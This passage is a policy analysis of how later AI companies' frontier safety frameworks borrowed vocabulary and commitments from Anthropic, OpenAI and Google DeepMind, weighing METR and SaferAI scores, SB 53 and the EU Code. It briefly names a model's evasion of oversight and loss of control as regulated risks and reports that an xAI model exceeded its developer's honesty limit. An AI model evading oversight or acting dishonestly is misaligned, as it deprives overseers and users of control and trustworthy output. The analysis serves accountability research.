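The Forum defines capability thresholds as levels of capability at which, "absent mitigation measures", a model may pose unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind uses the same phrase to define its Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind is a member of the Forum and had built its framework around such levels since May 2024, so the Forum probably took at least the idea from it.

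The source of another shared phrase, "warrant deeper inspection", is harder to trace. The Forum uses it for model risks that thresholds flag, and Microsoft uses it for models that its leading indicators flag. Microsoft both contributes to and uses the Forum's papers, so either could have written the phrase first. Microsoft also drew on a later Forum report about risk categories and thresholds for its 2026 framework.

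Amazon took the names of its two evaluation steps from the Forum, but probably not its name for thresholds. The Forum's paper on thresholds does not use the term "critical capability", and Google DeepMind remains the most likely source.

### Cohere and Nvidia

The common sources did not dictate the form of a framework, since companies that read them produced different ones. Cohere was one of the sixteen companies at Seoul, but METR found only four of its nine elements in Cohere's framework: security for weights, deployment mitigations, accountability and updates. METR found those four and a condition for halting development in Nvidia's framework. By METR's count, Microsoft's, Meta's and G42's frameworks have all nine, and Amazon's lacks only a condition for halting development.

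The two companies also chose different risks. Cohere's framework covers malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as insecure code or illegal discrimination. Nvidia's includes cyber offence, CBRN and manipulation, but also large-scale unlawful discrimination, and it sorts models by capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Neither framework has capability thresholds. METR notes that both emphasise risks in particular areas of use, not only catastrophes.

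A developer in 2025 could therefore publish a safety framework without capability thresholds, the main structure of the leading companies' frameworks, but Amazon, Microsoft and G42 chose to use them. This makes it more likely that the source frameworks influenced these companies, either directly or through METR and the Forum. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies that expected to build highly capable general models may have wanted capability thresholds anyway.

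### What SB 53 and the EU Code require

Law became a common source only in the second half of 2025. In the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature notes that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

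SB 53 requires a framework from "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must describe how they approach ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
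3. applying mitigations based on the results
4. reviewing those results and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework
7. securing the weights of unreleased models
8. responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the process internally
10. managing the risks of internal use, including a model's evasion of oversight

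This list resembles METR's but omits halting conditions. A company has to describe how it reviews its mitigations before deployment, but it doesn't have to say what result would stop the deployment. The first requirement also gives companies a reason to cite NIST or the Forum instead of a competitor, which makes acknowledgements an even less reliable guide to where a framework's wording came from.

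The EU Code has stricter requirements for thresholds. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its requirements, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, begin with a framework that defines "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable, be based on capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also describe the mitigations each tier would require and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far.

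Under the Code, a framework must also state when the company runs lighter tests, who is responsible for risk, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed. The company must review the framework at least every twelve months once its model is on the market, check its own compliance, and record every change in a changelog. It must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

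Here, too, ideas travelled in both directions. Experts drafted the chapter using several rounds of feedback from AI companies. Its examples of a risk score include "moderate" and "critical", both of which Meta had used as grades in February 2025.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta and Nvidia are not on the list. Cohere may not have to write capability tiers despite signing, because the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

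### Microsoft's changes of February 2026

Microsoft attributes its revision to the EU Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Its change log lists changes in scope, schedule and categories that an outsider might otherwise have attributed to other companies' influence.

Microsoft previously chose which models to screen based on its own expectations and a limit of 10²⁶ operations. It now screens any model that falls under the frontier requirements of the applicable laws. This could cover more models, because the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. For models that Microsoft fine-tunes, the limit is a third of the computing power used for the original model, or a third of 10²⁵ operations if Microsoft doesn't know that amount. Microsoft does not explain the 10²⁵ figure, but it matches the European threshold, which suggests that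 it came from the law rather than from a competitor.

Microsoft reports that it aligned its update schedule with "regulatory obligations". It now discusses possible improvements at least every twelve months and publishes material revisions within 30 days of adopting them. Both periods match SB 53. Under METR's template, a company would publish changes when it adopted them, and Microsoft still says it may do this where appropriate. The passage seems to combine METR's wording with California's less strict deadline. Microsoft also changed how often it repeats its deeper assessments, but it attributes that change to emerging industry standards, not to law.

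The new categories, loss of control and harmful manipulation, are two of the four systemic risks that xAI later credited to the Code. SB 53 covers models that evade control, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so the Code is the likelier source for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added that category in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the Code, and may have been responding to it too. The similarity between the Google DeepMind and Microsoft frameworks is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft copied Google DeepMind.

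Microsoft's lack of thresholds for these two categories seems inconsistent with the Code. Signatories may replace tiers with other criteria only for risks that the Code doesn't specify, and xAI's account indicates that the Code specifies both of these. Microsoft may have given the AI Office more detail than it published. Its position is easier to defend under SB 53, which requires companies to describe their approach to thresholds but doesn't require the thresholds to be measurable.

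### Promises that California can enforce

The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer that fails "to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue over a violation.

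The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a small start-up can break its published framework without incurring it. Smaller companies that train frontier models still have other duties under the law, such as publishing transparency reports, reporting critical safety incidents and not retaliating against whistleblowers. For a company just over the revenue limit, the maximum penalty is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for Microsoft or Amazon it is a much smaller share. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so if a company releases a model without a promised safeguard, the total could depend on whether a court treats this as one violation or many.

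The penalty covers promises in the framework, which the law defines as a company's protocols for catastrophic risk. If Microsoft, as a large frontier developer, released a frontier model that still had a high CBRN score after mitigation, the Attorney General could point to the rule in Microsoft's framework that requires a low or medium score. A promise about manipulation would probably be harder to enforce, because manipulation alone is outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

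Promises a company makes outside its framework have less legal protection. OpenAI set out its critical security requirements for Astra in blog posts, and departing from them would not automatically breach its framework. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that keeps a promise until it changes its mind has not necessarily made a false statement. The law has no similar good-faith exemption for breaking the framework.

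A company may also amend the framework without the state's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California can therefore punish a company for breaking a commitment that is still in force, but not for weakening the commitment through this process.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count how much detail California expects among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

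Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of whether large developers comply with their frameworks, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The full reports will go to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency, and the public will see redacted summaries.

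## Whether the commitments came with the vocabulary

California can fine a company for breaking a promise in its framework, but only if the promise is definite enough to break. A sceptic could argue that few of the later companies made any such promise, and that they mostly took over the language of the first three. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company has made a commitment only if outsiders can tell what triggers it, what the company must then do, and what has to stop in the meantime.
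2. Many of the nine later frameworks leave at least one of these open.
3. The source frameworks settled all three.
4. So the later companies took the vocabulary without the commitments.

The argument needs the claim about the source frameworks, because nobody can leave out a commitment that was never there.

### Vague promises and who interprets them

The definition of a commitment is too strict. Drivers have a legal duty to take reasonable care, which is no more precise than "appropriate safeguards", yet it binds them because a court decides what was reasonable. A vague promise in a safety framework could bind a company in the same way if someone else decided whether the company had kept it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, marks down phrases such as "we may consider", but also accepts that outside auditors can hold a company to account by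 checking what it does, even without firm public promises.

Few of the later companies have an independent check on whether they keep their commitments. G42 comes closest, promising annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework. Microsoft subjects its framework to independent internal audit, though SaferAI found it unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only whether staff followed the procedure. Six of the nine later companies score zero for internal audit, as does OpenAI. Amazon has outside experts review some of its tests, but its own leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Until Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, most of these companies can decide for themselves what the vague clauses in their frameworks mean.

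It is fair to judge the frameworks as promises, because the companies at Seoul promised governments that they would say publicly what they would do, and SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with what they wrote. A defender could argue that frameworks are mainly for a company's own learning, and that a company still working out its methods should keep the text loose. SaferAI considers learning a legitimate purpose and thinks current frameworks suit it better than they suit public accountability.

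### METR's count for the later frameworks alone

METR's December 2025 comparison lists which companies' frameworks contain each of nine elements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine, so the totals for all twelve companies make the later frameworks look more complete than they are. The table therefore excludes those three companies.

| Element | Later frameworks that have it | Missing from |
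|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | 9 | – |
| Accountability | 9 | – |
| Rules for updating the framework | 9 | – |
| Security for model weights | 8 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 6 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Timing of evaluations | 6 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
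| Full elicitation of capabilities | 4 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Only three elements appear in all nine frameworks: safeguards, people responsible for them and a way to revise the document. A careful software company would have these for any product. The elements specific to if-then commitments are less common. Elicitation is the rarest, although the others depend on it, because a threshold offers no protection if the tests underestimate the model's capabilities.

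Six of the nine have both a capability threshold and at least one halting condition. Naver and Nvidia have a halting condition but no capability threshold to trigger it, and Cohere has neither. METR's table alone shows that three of the nine leave out an essential part of an if-then commitment.

For the other six, the answer depends on how strong the clauses are, but the table records only whether they are present. Both Nvidia's undefined "mechanisms to pause development" and Anthropic's detailed pledge of May 2025 count as conditions for halting development.

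### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* goes further by scoring how fully and firmly each text covers a practice. The researchers adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups. Scores on each criterion run from 0 per cent if the framework doesn't mention the practice, through 25 for partial coverage and 50 for moderate coverage with important gaps, up to 100 if nothing is missing. Two researchers gave the first scores, two others checked them for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so the results don't reflect the policy's February 2026 change.

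The table averages the companies' scores for each group of criteria.

| Group of criteria | Three source frameworks | Nine later frameworks | Highest later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 27% | 13% | Meta, 23% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 23% | 15% | Meta, 27% |
| Treating risks | 35% | 16% | Microsoft, 28% |
| Governing risks | 32% | 19% | G42, 38% |
| Overall | 29% | 16% | G42, 24% |

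The source frameworks scored almost twice as high on average. Anthropic scored 34 per cent and OpenAI 33, but Google DeepMind scored 20, below both G42 and Meta.

The scores for individual categories give the sceptic some support. The later frameworks average 21 per cent for describing measurable signs of danger, including capability thresholds, compared with 30 per cent for the source frameworks. The averages are 17 and 33 per cent for the safeguards themselves, and 14 and 38 per cent for continued testing of models and safeguards. The gap is smallest for describing dangers and largest for promising to keep checking for them, as one would expect if companies adopted descriptions more readily than commitments.

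SaferAI gave no company more than 50 per cent on its criterion for halting. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50 per cent, Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft and Nvidia 25, Google DeepMind and Naver 10, and Cohere 0. SaferAI's reasons included the word "uniquely" in Meta's clause and the fact that OpenAI did not mention withdrawing a model already in use.

The study's overall pattern is more reliable than any single score, and some of the scores are hard to accept. The study calls xAI's commitment to halting heavily hedged, because xAI says only that it "may" shut a system down, but scores it the same as Anthropic's pledge to pause training. It also gives xAI no credit for measurable limits on how often safeguards fail, although xAI's August 2025 framework set such a limit for restricted questions.

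### Where later companies did better

On 21 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, at least one later company scored higher than all three of the first companies. On 22, one of the first three scored higher than all nine later ones. With nine companies against three, the later group had more chances to produce a high score, and some of its leads are tiny, such as 10 per cent against zero for seeking out unknown risks. But other leads are substantial:

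- Meta scored 27 per cent for analysing and evaluating risks, ahead of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (both 21) and one point behind OpenAI. It describes the outcomes it wants to prevent and traces how a model could bring them about. One is the fully automated takeover of a large company's network that follows the best security practices.
- Amazon scored 74 per cent for its security measures, against 40 for Anthropic and OpenAI. It fills nearly three pages with them, names its encryption standards, and uses mathematical methods to check critical components.
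- Microsoft did best at naming the people responsible for risks, because it delegates that authority to designated senior executives.
- Nvidia did best at planning for incidents. It promises regular safety drills, which OpenAI had included in its 2023 framework and removed in 2025.
- G42 was the only company with a well-defined risk committee at management level. Its members include the general counsel and the head of technology risk.

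G42 may have scored well partly because its framework and the test reflect the same group's ideas. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, and its researchers co-wrote the paper from which the criteria come. The study also doesn't assess whether a promised measure is well designed. It gave G42 90 per cent for its descriptions of security levels, although the top two levels are nearly indistinguishable. Leaving G42 out lowers the later companies' overall average only from 16 to 15 per cent, so the general comparison still holds.

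These leads show that some later clauses are stricter, but SaferAI suggests this may be because a company behind the frontier feels less pressure to carry out its promises, and so risks less by publishing ambitious ones. Some leads have also disappeared. Naver's fixed testing schedule scored 90 per cent, compared with 10 for Google DeepMind's and zero for OpenAI's, but Naver dropped it in July 2026. The study judged xAI's account of the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon the best published risk model of any company, but xAI had removed it a week before Naver's change.

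### Grades from 2025 and 2026

Newer ratings cover only two of the later companies, Meta and xAI, in detail. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each, and those of Meta and xAI a D+. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Each grade averages the judgements of a panel of experts. The 2026 index doesn't cover Amazon, Microsoft or G42.

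The first three companies are still ahead, but Meta is now only one step behind Google DeepMind. Meta had published a fuller framework in the meantime, with more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats.

Anthropic's grade rose in the same half-year that it added conditions to its promise to pause, a change the index recommends reversing. The grades are poor evidence about commitments because the panel grades the whole framework, including how a company identifies and governs risks. A more detailed document can therefore earn a better grade even as one of its main promises gets weaker.

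The panel found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The panel's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so this criticism applies to xAI's earlier framework, which, unlike the later one, set numerical thresholds.

### Whether the source frameworks had commitments to copy

The source frameworks only partly settled the trigger, the response and which activities had to stop. Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to settling all three for ASL-3, and OpenAI's 2023 rules tied both release and further development to a risk grade. Google DeepMind's first version left the safeguards for each Critical Capability Level undecided, so Amazon could not have copied a definite response from it.

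The source frameworks have also become looser, as SaferAI shows by comparing successive versions. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind removed an example, doubling the pace of AI research, from one threshold. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and changed its promise that a safety case "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Anthropic weakened its ASL-3 security standard on insider threats a week before it released Claude Opus 4, which needed that standard. OpenAI dropped its programme for finding unknown kinds of risk.

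According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally by July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the view of the institute's panel that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in the institute's summary that companies had backed away from releasing new systems only with suitable safety measures. The finding casts doubt on the 50 per cent that SaferAI gave Meta for halting, since that score was for Meta's earlier framework.

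There is good evidence that the first companies have similar gaps and have loosened their promises. But that doesn't make the later frameworks more definite, and most of the loosening came too late to explain what the later companies wrote in February 2025. The sceptic's best single case is Microsoft, which took OpenAI's grades without its limit on further development, though that limit was still in force then.

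Later companies have loosened their frameworks too. In its draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to telling law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August 2025, it had dropped the first commitment and changed the second to "we may notify".

### Promises that no model has triggered

A company whose models are far below its thresholds has had no reason to act, so its inaction doesn't show that its promises are empty. Events in 2025 are consistent with this. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes three developers that strengthened their security, release controls and monitoring because tests could not rule out that new models would help people make biological weapons. The three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had the most capable models and the oldest frameworks.

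The defence fits Amazon best among the later companies. Amazon's published evaluations placed its models below its thresholds, although Nova Premier showed some of the abilities needed to cross the biological one. The defence doesn't fit xAI, which released a model that exceeded the company's honesty limit. There is too little public evidence to say whether any model from G42 or Microsoft has come near a threshold.

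The defence also relies on the company's own tests to show that its models are far below the thresholds. Five of the nine later frameworks contain no commitment to full elicitation, so the companies using them could fail to notice when they need to act.

Even where the defence works, it explains only why a company hasn't carried out a promise, not why the promise is vague. Anthropic wrote fairly precise rules for ASL-3 in 2023, when its best model was at ASL-2. A company has the most freedom to write precise rules at that stage, before a valuable model depends on how the company interprets them.

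### Comparison and enforcement

Shared terms may be valuable even when companies' commitments differ. Because six of the later frameworks have capability thresholds, anyone can compare Amazon's with Google DeepMind's and see which one a model would reach first. SaferAI adds that once one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. The comparisons in SaferAI's and METR's studies are the best evidence that shared terms help.

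SaferAI's comparison also helps show which gaps a company could close now. A company that matched the best peer on each criterion would score 75 per cent in governance, where the median is 20, but only 39 per cent in analysing and evaluating risks. SaferAI suggests that suitable governance practices, such as risk committees and internal audits, already exist in banking and other industries and that AI companies haven't adopted them. The score for analysing and evaluating risks is perhaps lower because nobody has yet developed good methods. If so, it is unfair to single out later companies for imprecise thresholds, since the first three don't have precise ones either. A weak halting clause is harder to excuse, because a company can already write down what it will stop doing and who can order the halt, even if deciding when a model is dangerous may need new science.

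Shared vocabulary can also mislead. For example, "critical" has different meanings in different frameworks. Companies that compare themselves with rivals can use the comparison to lower their standards as well as to raise them.

The claim that common terms make enforcement easier has less support. SB 53 holds each company to its own framework, so a California court would need to know what Amazon means by a Critical Capability Threshold, and Google DeepMind's similar term would be of little help. Common terms could help an auditor who checks several companies, but each clause must still be specific enough to enforce.

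### The four questions applied to five companies

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and G42 did take on one kind of commitment, a procedure for deciding whether a model can go ahead. SaferAI gave each of them 75 per cent for this, the same score as Anthropic and OpenAI. The four companies say who decides and on what basis, but they are much less definite about which results would oblige the decision-makers to refuse.

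The table applies the four questions from the first section to these companies and xAI. It uses Meta's framework of February 2025, since replaced, and two versions of xAI's. None of the texts answers every question definitely. Most of the clearest triggers stop only a release, while the clauses that also stop development usually let the company decide when they apply. Microsoft's framework contains both kinds, and xAI moved from the first kind to the second in June 2026. A pause in development harms a company far more than a delayed release, so the company has a reason to keep control of the trigger.

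| Framework | Is the trigger definite? | Is the response definite? | What stops until it is ready? | Can the company set the rule aside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | Partly: one described threshold in each domain, but no figure for "material uplift" | Partly: safeguards must pass a second evaluation, with no stated pass mark | Public release | It has no written exception, but its leaders judge the safeguards |
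| Microsoft, February 2026 | For release, mostly: described grades for three of five capabilities. For development, no | For release, yes: a score of low or medium after mitigation. For development, no | Release and development | It has no written exception, but executives judge the risk; it publishes material revisions within 30 days |
| Meta, February 2025 | Partly: described scenarios, but a critical model must "uniquely" enable one | Hardly: risk must fall to "moderate" for release, and mitigations must be adequate for development | Release at the high level, development at the critical level | It can look for other barriers to the catastrophe and grade the model again |
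| G42, February 2025 | Partly: some described abilities in biology and cybersecurity, with no measurable limits | Partly: each level names the attackers to stop, but no test of success | Release if protection against misuse falls short; further development of the model if security does | It judges its own levels, with a yearly external audit of compliance |
| xAI, December 2025 | Yes for two test scores; no for cyberattacks | Yes for those two: the scores must be within the limits | Release | Yes, if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks; it need not tell the public |
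| xAI, June 2026 | No: it mentions risk tiers but doesn't describe them | No: risks must be "acceptable" | Development, sale and use | It decides what is acceptable |
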